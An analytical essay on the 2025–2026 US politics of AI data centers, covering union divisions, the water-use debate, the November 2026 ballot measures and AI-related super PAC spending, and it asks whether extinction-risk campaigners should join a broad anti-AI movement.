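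Politicians who want to regulate data centers have found it hard to win unions' support. In Colorado, state senator Cathy Kipp added tax breaks to a bill on clean energy for data centers because she knew it could not pass without labor's support. Climate Jobs Colorado, a coalition that includes the AFL-CIO and the Laborers' union, still opposed it. The coalition's director thought developers might move to Wyoming and burn fossil fuels there. Kipp withdrew the bill in May.

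In Maine, unions supported a bill to study possible restrictions but withdrew their support after legislators added a temporary ban on new data centers. Governor Janet Mills then vetoed the bill. The unions' withdrawal may not have caused the veto, but it shows how narrow the agreement was. The unions could accept a study that might lead to limits, but not a pause during the study.

As in the dispute over Keystone XL, construction unions are defending projects that other unions oppose. But this time the other unions fear for their members' jobs as well as the environment, so a compromise may be harder to reach. Some construction unions are threatening to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose projects, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article.

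Companies value construction unions partly because they speak up for unpopular projects at council meetings. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that this lets the unions make demands about safety, job protection and how companies share profits. A building-trades council could, for example, refuse to speak for a developer whose main customer opposed AI safety laws. Its members would lose some work as a result, so other unions would need to offer something in return.

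### Is the water argument true?

Many people who live near proposed data centers worry most about water. On 23 September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to try to stop a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. More than a hundred of them spoke, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. In November the township imposed a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew. The news site Heatmap found that water was the most common reason for local opposition in press reports across the country.

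Understanding AI calls the water issue "greatly exaggerated" and says some safety advocates agree. It argues that data centers use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure. The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* takes the concern more seriously and notes that a large data center can use up to 5 million gallons a day.

Both positions have some support, because one is about the country and the other about a single town. An American household uses roughly 300 gallons of water a day, so a site using 5 million gallons a day would need as much as about 17,000 households. That could overwhelm the local supply in a place the size of Howell Township. But few sites can use that much. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all US data centers together used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, or just under 50 million a day. Ten sites using 5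 million gallons a day would account for that entire amount, and the country had thousands of data centers.

Americans take more than 300 billion gallons of water a day from rivers, lakes and wells, and cooling data centers accounts for a tiny share of that. Including the water that power plants use to supply the data centers' electricity raises the laboratory's estimate about twelvefold, but the total is still well under 1 per cent. These figures are now too low because data centers have grown quickly since 2023, but data centers are still not among the country's main users of water.

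The complaint about electricity is stronger. The Nation cites projections that data centers will use between 9.5 and 15.3 per cent of US electricity by 2030. Utilities sometimes charge all their customers for new power lines and plants. In *Data Centers Are Suddenly Everywhere in Democratic Campaigns*, the Democratic pollster Zac McCrary said that voters were already angry about their bills and that data centers gave them something to blame.

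A safety campaigner who thinks the water argument is mostly false cannot honestly repeat it. Repeating it would also be risky for a group that asks the public to trust its technical judgment about a danger nobody has seen. If a company showed that the group had misled people about water, many would reasonably doubt its warnings about extinction. But attacking the argument in public would give developers a quotation to use against the group's own allies.

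Staying silent is easier, but it stops working once a reporter or legislator asks a direct question. The campaigner could then truthfully say that water use matters in some places and depends on the site's design, and put more weight on electricity bills. Safety groups and neighbors could also jointly ask companies to publish their water use, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose. People can support that whether they expect the figures to be high or low.

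A Kansas voter worried about water and an engineer who thinks the worry is exaggerated could agree on a limit. One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 330 households. If the worry is exaggerated, most developers can comply. But a limit on water does not address the risk of extinction, because a company can install closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, and train the same models.

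### What voters decided in November

By the autumn, opposition to data centers had spread well beyond the left. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium. Weeks later Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new connections to the power grid during an audit. Mother Jones' *Anti-populism is reshaping American politics* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of the politicians who had publicly opposed data centers by 2025 were Republicans, who tended to object more to tax breaks and strain on the grid than to environmental damage.

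On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the industry lost 40. Some news outlets counted as many as 47 measures, with equally lopsided results. Some measures were outright bans, while many were much milder. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that bans in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes caps that apply only above 25 megawatts and pauses of 180 days. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

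These were also small elections. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts 265,967 votes across 47 measures, an average of fewer than 6,000 each, with 77 per cent for restrictions. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that citizens' initiatives produced more than half of the measures, so opponents were already organised in many of the places that voted. The results are therefore better evidence of how strongly some towns feel than of what the whole country wants, although polls also show wide opposition to local data centers.

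Democrats who campaigned against data centers won some major races, but they disagreed about what was wrong with the centers and what to do about them.

| Winning Democrat | Office | Main complaint or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sherrod Brown | US Senate, Ohio | Data centers raise electricity bills |
| Abdul El-Sayed | US Senate, Michigan | Corporate money lets developers override communities |
| James Talarico | US Senate, Texas | Tighter rules |
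| Gina Hinojosa | Governor, Texas | An immediate statewide moratorium |
| Keisha Lance Bottoms | Governor, Georgia | A moratorium, because of environmental damage and cost |
| Peter Hubbard | Georgia Public Service Commission | Tax breaks and new power plants for wealthy companies |

Most of these complaints would apply equally to a data center that ran no AI. For example, a law that made developers pay for their own electricity would address Brown's complaint and one of Hubbard's without affecting how anyone develops AI. The Republican strategist Joseph Lopez sees the issue as less local. He told Jacobson, in *Ballot box uprising reveals 'thorny issue' likely to aggravate GOP for years*, that data centers had become a "concrete local embodiment of the broader AI anxiety". Rachel O'Leary Carmona of the Women's March made both kinds of argument, blaming construction sites for trafficking and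 AI for job loss and exploitation.

It is unclear how many races the issue decided. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. Slade and colleagues, of the progressive outlet More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium. But Democrats won by a landslide, so many of these candidates would probably have won anyway. Better evidence comes from places such as southern New Jersey. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* describes a Republican congressman there who had supported an unpopular data center and lost a district he won by 17 points in 2024.

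Politicians who agree on a moratorium can still disagree about when it should end. In Ohio, both candidates for governor promised to halt new projects. The Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, would have ended the halt once legislators required data centers to give free electricity to nearby residents, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). Abbott's pause depends on an audit of the grid, and Howell Township's was due to end after six months. Under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, building could not resume until AI was safe and its profits were shared. The conditions for lifting a moratorium show whose problem it is meant to solve, so a safety group that joins a campaign for one should check them carefully.

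### Do local victories slow AI or move it?

Local campaigns stop some projects. Heatmap found that in 2025 companies cancelled more than 25 data centers, representing more than $50 billion in spending, after local opposition. Companies cancelled 40 per cent of the projects that met local opposition. Some of these projects might have failed anyway, since developers can also lose their financing, power supply or main customer.

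Cancelling a site does not reduce computing power if the company builds elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that localities have enacted more than 300 bans, but that these have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. Even if all three were cancelled, the loss would equal about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring into service by 2027. The bans probably had little effect because many places that passed them had no large project under way, and developers could choose from thousands of other places.

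The November measures have similar gaps. State laws often protect projects that already have approval. A cap of 25 megawatts also leaves room for smaller sites, and Tom's Hardware reports OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for projects of 20 to 30 megawatts. A company would need 40 sites of 25 megawatts to match a single one-gigawatt site. That would be expensive and awkward for training the biggest models, but more practical for running finished ones.

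Local limits can help part of the industry. According to the National Law Review, early market commentary suggests that existing data centers may charge higher rents because they will have fewer new competitors. Their owners would then benefit from the neighbors' campaign as Yandle's bootleggers benefited from the Baptists', though nobody has shown that the owners are supporting it.

So far, local victories have mostly moved AI development elsewhere. They have added some cost and delay, but there is little sign that they have made the most advanced models arrive later. A safety campaigner who spent a year on the fight in Howell Township would have achieved little for AI safety unless some of the residents went on to support wider rules.

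Statewide limits have a better chance of slowing AI. Texas has more data centers under construction than any other state, so companies would find it hard to avoid a long pause on grid connections there. CBS News reports that 75 per cent of the data centers under construction are in predominantly Republican states, so Hochul's moratorium in New York matters less than what officials do in states like Texas and Ohio. If several of those states halted construction together, companies could run short of sites with enough power. They might still go abroad, as OpenAI has done with a gigawatt project in the United Arab Emirates, which is why Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez paired their halt with an export ban.

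The industry's supporters are more likely to address the neighbors' concerns than the safety campaigners'. The Week's *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* reports that the Trump administration has invited Republican governors to sign a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which developers would pay their fair share of energy and water costs. If companies did pay their share, the pledge would be a partial remedy, like the 1969 decision to move missile sites away from the suburbs. Residents would have less reason to object, construction unions would keep their work, and companies could go on building.

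## Should people worried about extinction join a mass movement against AI companies?

The largest US protest about AI safety drew about 200 people, while hundreds attended a single planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township. People who fear extinction could reach far more supporters by joining a general movement against AI companies, but they disagree about whether such a movement would reduce the risk of extinction.

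### Too few to win alone

Transformer's April 2026 essay argues that safety campaigners spent years talking privately to researchers, executives and officials, and left the public to lobbyists and populists. Alex McCoy of Humans First said persuasion will never match the industry's money unless safety groups ally with constituencies that have power of their own. He expects Congress to deal with AI one way or another, and thinks the groups that organise will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, wants to work with parents and data-center opponents, and calls their concerns "side roads" to the same destination.

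The Future of Life Institute tried to assemble such allies at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Besides Sanders and Bannon, the line-up in The National included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the head of the actors' union, the Archbishop of San Francisco and the Republican congressman Chip Roy. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) also lists Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears. Some speakers hoped to reach voters before the midterm elections. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers wanted politicians to promise to make "safety as important as innovation", and thought this could help Democrats win.

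The event put people who fear extinction beside leaders of organisations with millions of members. But a union president does not commit her members to campaign about extinction by speaking at a conference, and Shuler and Sanders still disagreed about halting data centers.

### What a movement might do to the cause

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued against building a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He argues that people join a movement for a specific demand and often treat any change to it as betrayal, but AI safety policy has to change often because the technology does. For example, a movement formed around the 2023 demand for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would now want something unworkable, because companies passed that level long ago.

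Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count road deaths. AI safety campaigners would find it harder to convince their followers that a new demand was better than the old one, because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht therefore expects more popular causes, such as the environment or dislike of technology companies, to take over the movement.

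Leicht also worries about credibility. He thinks senators voted down the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If safety donors create popular groups, their opponents can dismiss all such opposition as astroturf (fake grassroots campaigning). When a reader objected, Leicht said that he opposes building public engagement strategically but still considers democratic engagement with AI important. He would rather see narrow organisations such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-made sexual images of children.

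McCoy and Leicht disagree largely about how much a popular AI law would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose that safety groups alone have a 5 per cent chance of passing a law worth 100 to them, while a mass movement has a 40 per cent chance of passing a different one. Ignoring the drawbacks of cooperation, the groups should join if the movement's law is worth more than 12.5 to them (0.05 × 100 ÷ 0.40). A law that required independent safety tests might well be worth that much. A law that only made data centers pay for their own electricity would be worth almost nothing, and could do harm if Congress then decided it had done enough about AI.

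But if McCoy is right that Congress will act anyway, safety groups that stay out will lose their say over what is in the law and still not prevent a weak one.

### The march in London

Campaigners tried the broad approach in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI organised a march with Pull the Plug, a new group whose co-founder, Frieda Lurken, had also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The marchers included illustrators who feared for their work, people worried about data centers' use of water, and a computing graduate who feared extinction. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

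In its press release, PauseAI (2026) asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. The organisers' joint demands to the British government, reported in MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), included a global pause and citizens' assemblies on AI with binding decisions, though an assembly might decide against a pause.

Two marchers went home unhappy for opposite reasons. Phil Hazelden, who fears extinction, called most of the speeches "frankly dumb", and told readers that he had not felt the other group was cooperating with him, as Understanding AI reports. sayyesdono, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, complained of "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" and thought that such AI hype was the worst possible basis for a popular front. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most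 tasks.)

Two marchers' blog posts are weak evidence of what 300 people thought, and PauseAI's British branch called the march a great success in *One year of PauseAI UK*. Both marchers objected to what speakers said. Organisers could reduce that problem by asking speakers to keep to the shared demands, though some groups would then have less reason to come.

Weak arguments are harder to deal with when they are popular. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* advises safety campaigners not to correct people's claims about data centers, because the corrections sound condescending and do the cause more harm than good. This is sensible advice for a conversation with a neighbor, but it is less useful to a campaigner who shares a stage with someone making a false claim, since the audience may assume she agrees.

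### Why the left distrusts safety groups

Many early AI safety researchers got money and recruits from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who said people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

One reason for distrust is that people worried about AI helped to create the industry. Fear of superintelligence was part of the motive for founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety disagreements and started a competitor. The safety researcher Daniel Filan compared this to the three biggest oil companies all having been founded by people worried about climate change. He made the comparison in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a survey of 17 safety experts. Their most common criticisms of their own field included insularity and too much theoretical argument.

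The left also notices who is missing from the field. Transformer reported that the San Francisco march was mostly men, nearly all of them white. Few people in the field have had the experiences that left-wing organisers want to put first, such as moderating violent content in Nairobi for very low pay. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, asked how anyone could find a solution that benefits him without knowing how he feels.

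Some safety campaigners have tried to improve relations. In February 2026, Nate Soares and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, met Sanders at their institute in Berkeley. But a meeting takes little effort, and potential allies can learn more about safety groups from who funds them and which politicians they support.

### Whose money?

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the model of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. The Baptists sincerely believed that AI was dangerous, while the bootleggers were executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free, open-source models. He thought that many apparent Baptists were bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups paid them to warn about AI. In 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Dossier's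 *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* likewise accused him of wanting a cartel whose rules smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

Anthropic gave critics more to object to in 2026 by donating $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit behind a network of super PACs that support stricter AI rules. Two former congressmen lead the group, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic was its only disclosed donor in March, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, a spokesman for the group said that it exists to advocate "public safeguards" and that the subject is too important for a few billionaires to decide.

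Andreessen has an interest as well, because his firm invests in AI companies. Gage reports that Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants one federal law to override state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. The network also has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors.

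Whether a rule would help Anthropic form a cartel depends on the rule. California's SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties, so it gives Anthropic little protection from start-ups. A rule requiring every developer to hold an expensive licence would give Anthropic much more. Unions and parents' groups could judge Public First by which kind of rule it supports. They could also ask whether it would support a rule that hurt Anthropic, such as the pause marchers demanded outside the company's offices.

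Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic that he would prefer that none of these PACs existed. But since they do, he is glad that some of the money favours regulation, a view an ally can take without trusting Anthropic.

Humans First raises the astroturf problem that worried Leicht. Mickle reports in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* that this conservative group came out of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. Critics can therefore portray the group as extinction campaigners posing as conservatives. Its chair is Amy Kremer, a former leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement. Kremer says she got involved because of the "monster of social media" and the lack of regulation.

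Both accounts can be true, because safety campaigners can set up a group and then hand it to someone with her own reasons for running it. Mickle also describes Bart and Amy Snyder, Indiana farmers and Trump supporters who had never been politically active before they sued to stop a data center 300 yards from their home. The astroturf charge fits the origins of some organisations much better than it fits local opposition like theirs. Those organisations could weaken the charge by disclosing their origins before an opponent does.

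### Rival candidates

In North Carolina's Democratic primary in March 2026, safety money helped defeat Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Public First's Democratic super PAC spent $1.62 million supporting the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly. Later that month, speakers at the San Francisco march were delighted that "we have Bernie on our side". In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. So the two camps can share Sanders's concern about AI and still oppose each other in elections.

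Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, lost Manhattan's Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that safety PACs spent $19 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Lasher then told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

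Both sides got little for their money. The safety PACs outspent their opponents by more than two to one and lost, though Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also wanted a halt to data centers. In a press article on Encode AI's website, Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired, suggested that the industry might have done better to support Bores.

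Bores's allies thought the attack had helped him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. It's plausible that the attack helped, but the money for Bores also made him better known.

### November and the Democratic wave

On 3 November, Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The table shows how the main AI groups did. The figures for the first two groups come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and the rest come from Gage.

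| Group | Main supporters | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Supports candidates friendly to the industry | 41 of 48 elected, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety donors | Supports candidates of both parties who favour stricter rules | 10 of 17 elected |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-company employees, two teachers' and professors' unions | Mainly attacks candidates friendly to the industry | All 5 targets lost |
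| Tomorrow Together | Veterans of Democratic campaigns | Attacks candidates friendly to the industry | All 6 targets lost |

The win rates depend heavily on which races a group chose. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats and lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. One was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Committees in or close to the network spent $4.8 million there for the Republican, Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

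Public First's results are more informative because it supported candidates from both parties. Gage lists four of its Democrats, all of whom won, and five of its Republicans. Only one of those Republicans won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In Florida's 25th district, the Republican it supported lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed in the primary. The candidates' party seems to have mattered much more than the safety network's support.

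Every candidate attacked by the two groups that ran against candidates lost. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Ohio senator, so they had only ten different targets between them, nine of whom were Republicans. If each of the nine already had an 80 per cent chance of losing, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance each, they would all lose 39 per cent of the time. A national swing against a party affects all its races at once, which makes it more likely that all nine would lose.

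The tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California whom Leading the Future had endorsed. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Guardrails Alliance spent money against Gomez and another $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. A Democratic wave does not explain why a Democratic incumbent lost, so this race is the best evidence of the group's influence, although Gomez may have had other weaknesses.

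The autumn elections were also a weak test of the two largest networks. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), an Intercept analysis of federal records found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

For people considering a broad movement, Guardrails Alliance may be the most interesting of the four. AI-company employees and teachers' unions both fund it, despite the left's distrust of people who work in the industry. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the alliance's sister organisation, Guardrails Action, warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. The partners could choose common opponents without agreeing on which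 danger from AI is the worst.

### Did AI decide the vote?

The NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers an important factor may give an exaggerated impression of how much the issue drove votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 per cent called it "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called it "major". In a New York Times/Siena survey, AI and data centers ranked only 19th among issues (The Blaze, 2026). The Republican pollster Cygnal found that AI drove the votes of 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

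These results can all be right because the questions differ. A voter can call data centers a major issue but choose a candidate because of the economy. That voter counts towards NBC's 56 per cent but not Cygnal's 1 per cent. The ratings show that many people cared about data centers, but the rankings suggest that few would have changed their vote over that issue alone.

The Blaze took the ranking from Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group. He also pointed out that Democrats running for governor who did not support data-center bans did better than those who did. But candidates may have called for bans mainly in difficult races, such as the one in Texas, so the comparison does not show that bans lost votes. Cygnal's respondents still named AI companies and data centers among the industries that Democrats should crack down on.

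None of these polls measured how many people voted because they feared extinction. PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) cites a September Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought AI could "destroy humanity". But campaigns did not have to rely on this belief. *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a summary of a Politico investigation by the Israeli news site ynet, attributes the safety side's success to recasting the fear of extinction as concerns about jobs, children's safety and data centers. It reports 659 Democratic campaign advertisements about data centers in this election cycle and none between 2020 and 2024.

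Sherman recommended roughly this, but Leicht feared it because the new members of Congress can keep their promises about electricity bills and children without doing anything about extinction.

### Has one party taken over the cause?

Several Democrats treated the result as a mandate. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, called it a top priority to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas. On 25 November, NJTODAY.NEWS reported that the environmental group Climate Power was publicising a poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026).

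Voters are probably less divided than this suggests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed data centers in their own community. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 76 per cent did in the NBC exit poll, which must include many people who voted Republican. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate primary in June while attacking AI money. Carson thinks the results will make politicians in both parties more critical of technology companies by 2028.

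Republican politicians could also draw the opposite conclusion. Most of the Republicans Public First spent money to support lost anyway, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas lost even after he turned against data centers. A Republican who expects Democrats to use the issue against her whatever she does has less reason to risk a quarrel with Trump. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a left-wing writer worries that AI risk is almost inevitably becoming a dispute between left and right, which would mean "a lot of trouble".

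By early December, the election had changed politicians' plans more than it had changed the law. The new Congress was not due to meet until January, and Lori Trahan's Republican co-author had not accepted her changes to their bill on advanced AI. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million and said it was preparing for 2028.

A federal AI law will probably still need some Republican votes and Trump's signature, so safety groups that want one have good reason not to join a movement that mainly elects Democrats. They can still work with its members on particular bills, as Leicht's narrow organisations would, and keep working with Republicans such as Fiefia and Marsha Blackburn. Staying outside the movement gives them less influence over what it says about AI. Campaigners who want a pause that neither party's leaders support may decide that Republican votes aren't worth that loss of influence,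 because for them a few more votes for a milder bill would change little.
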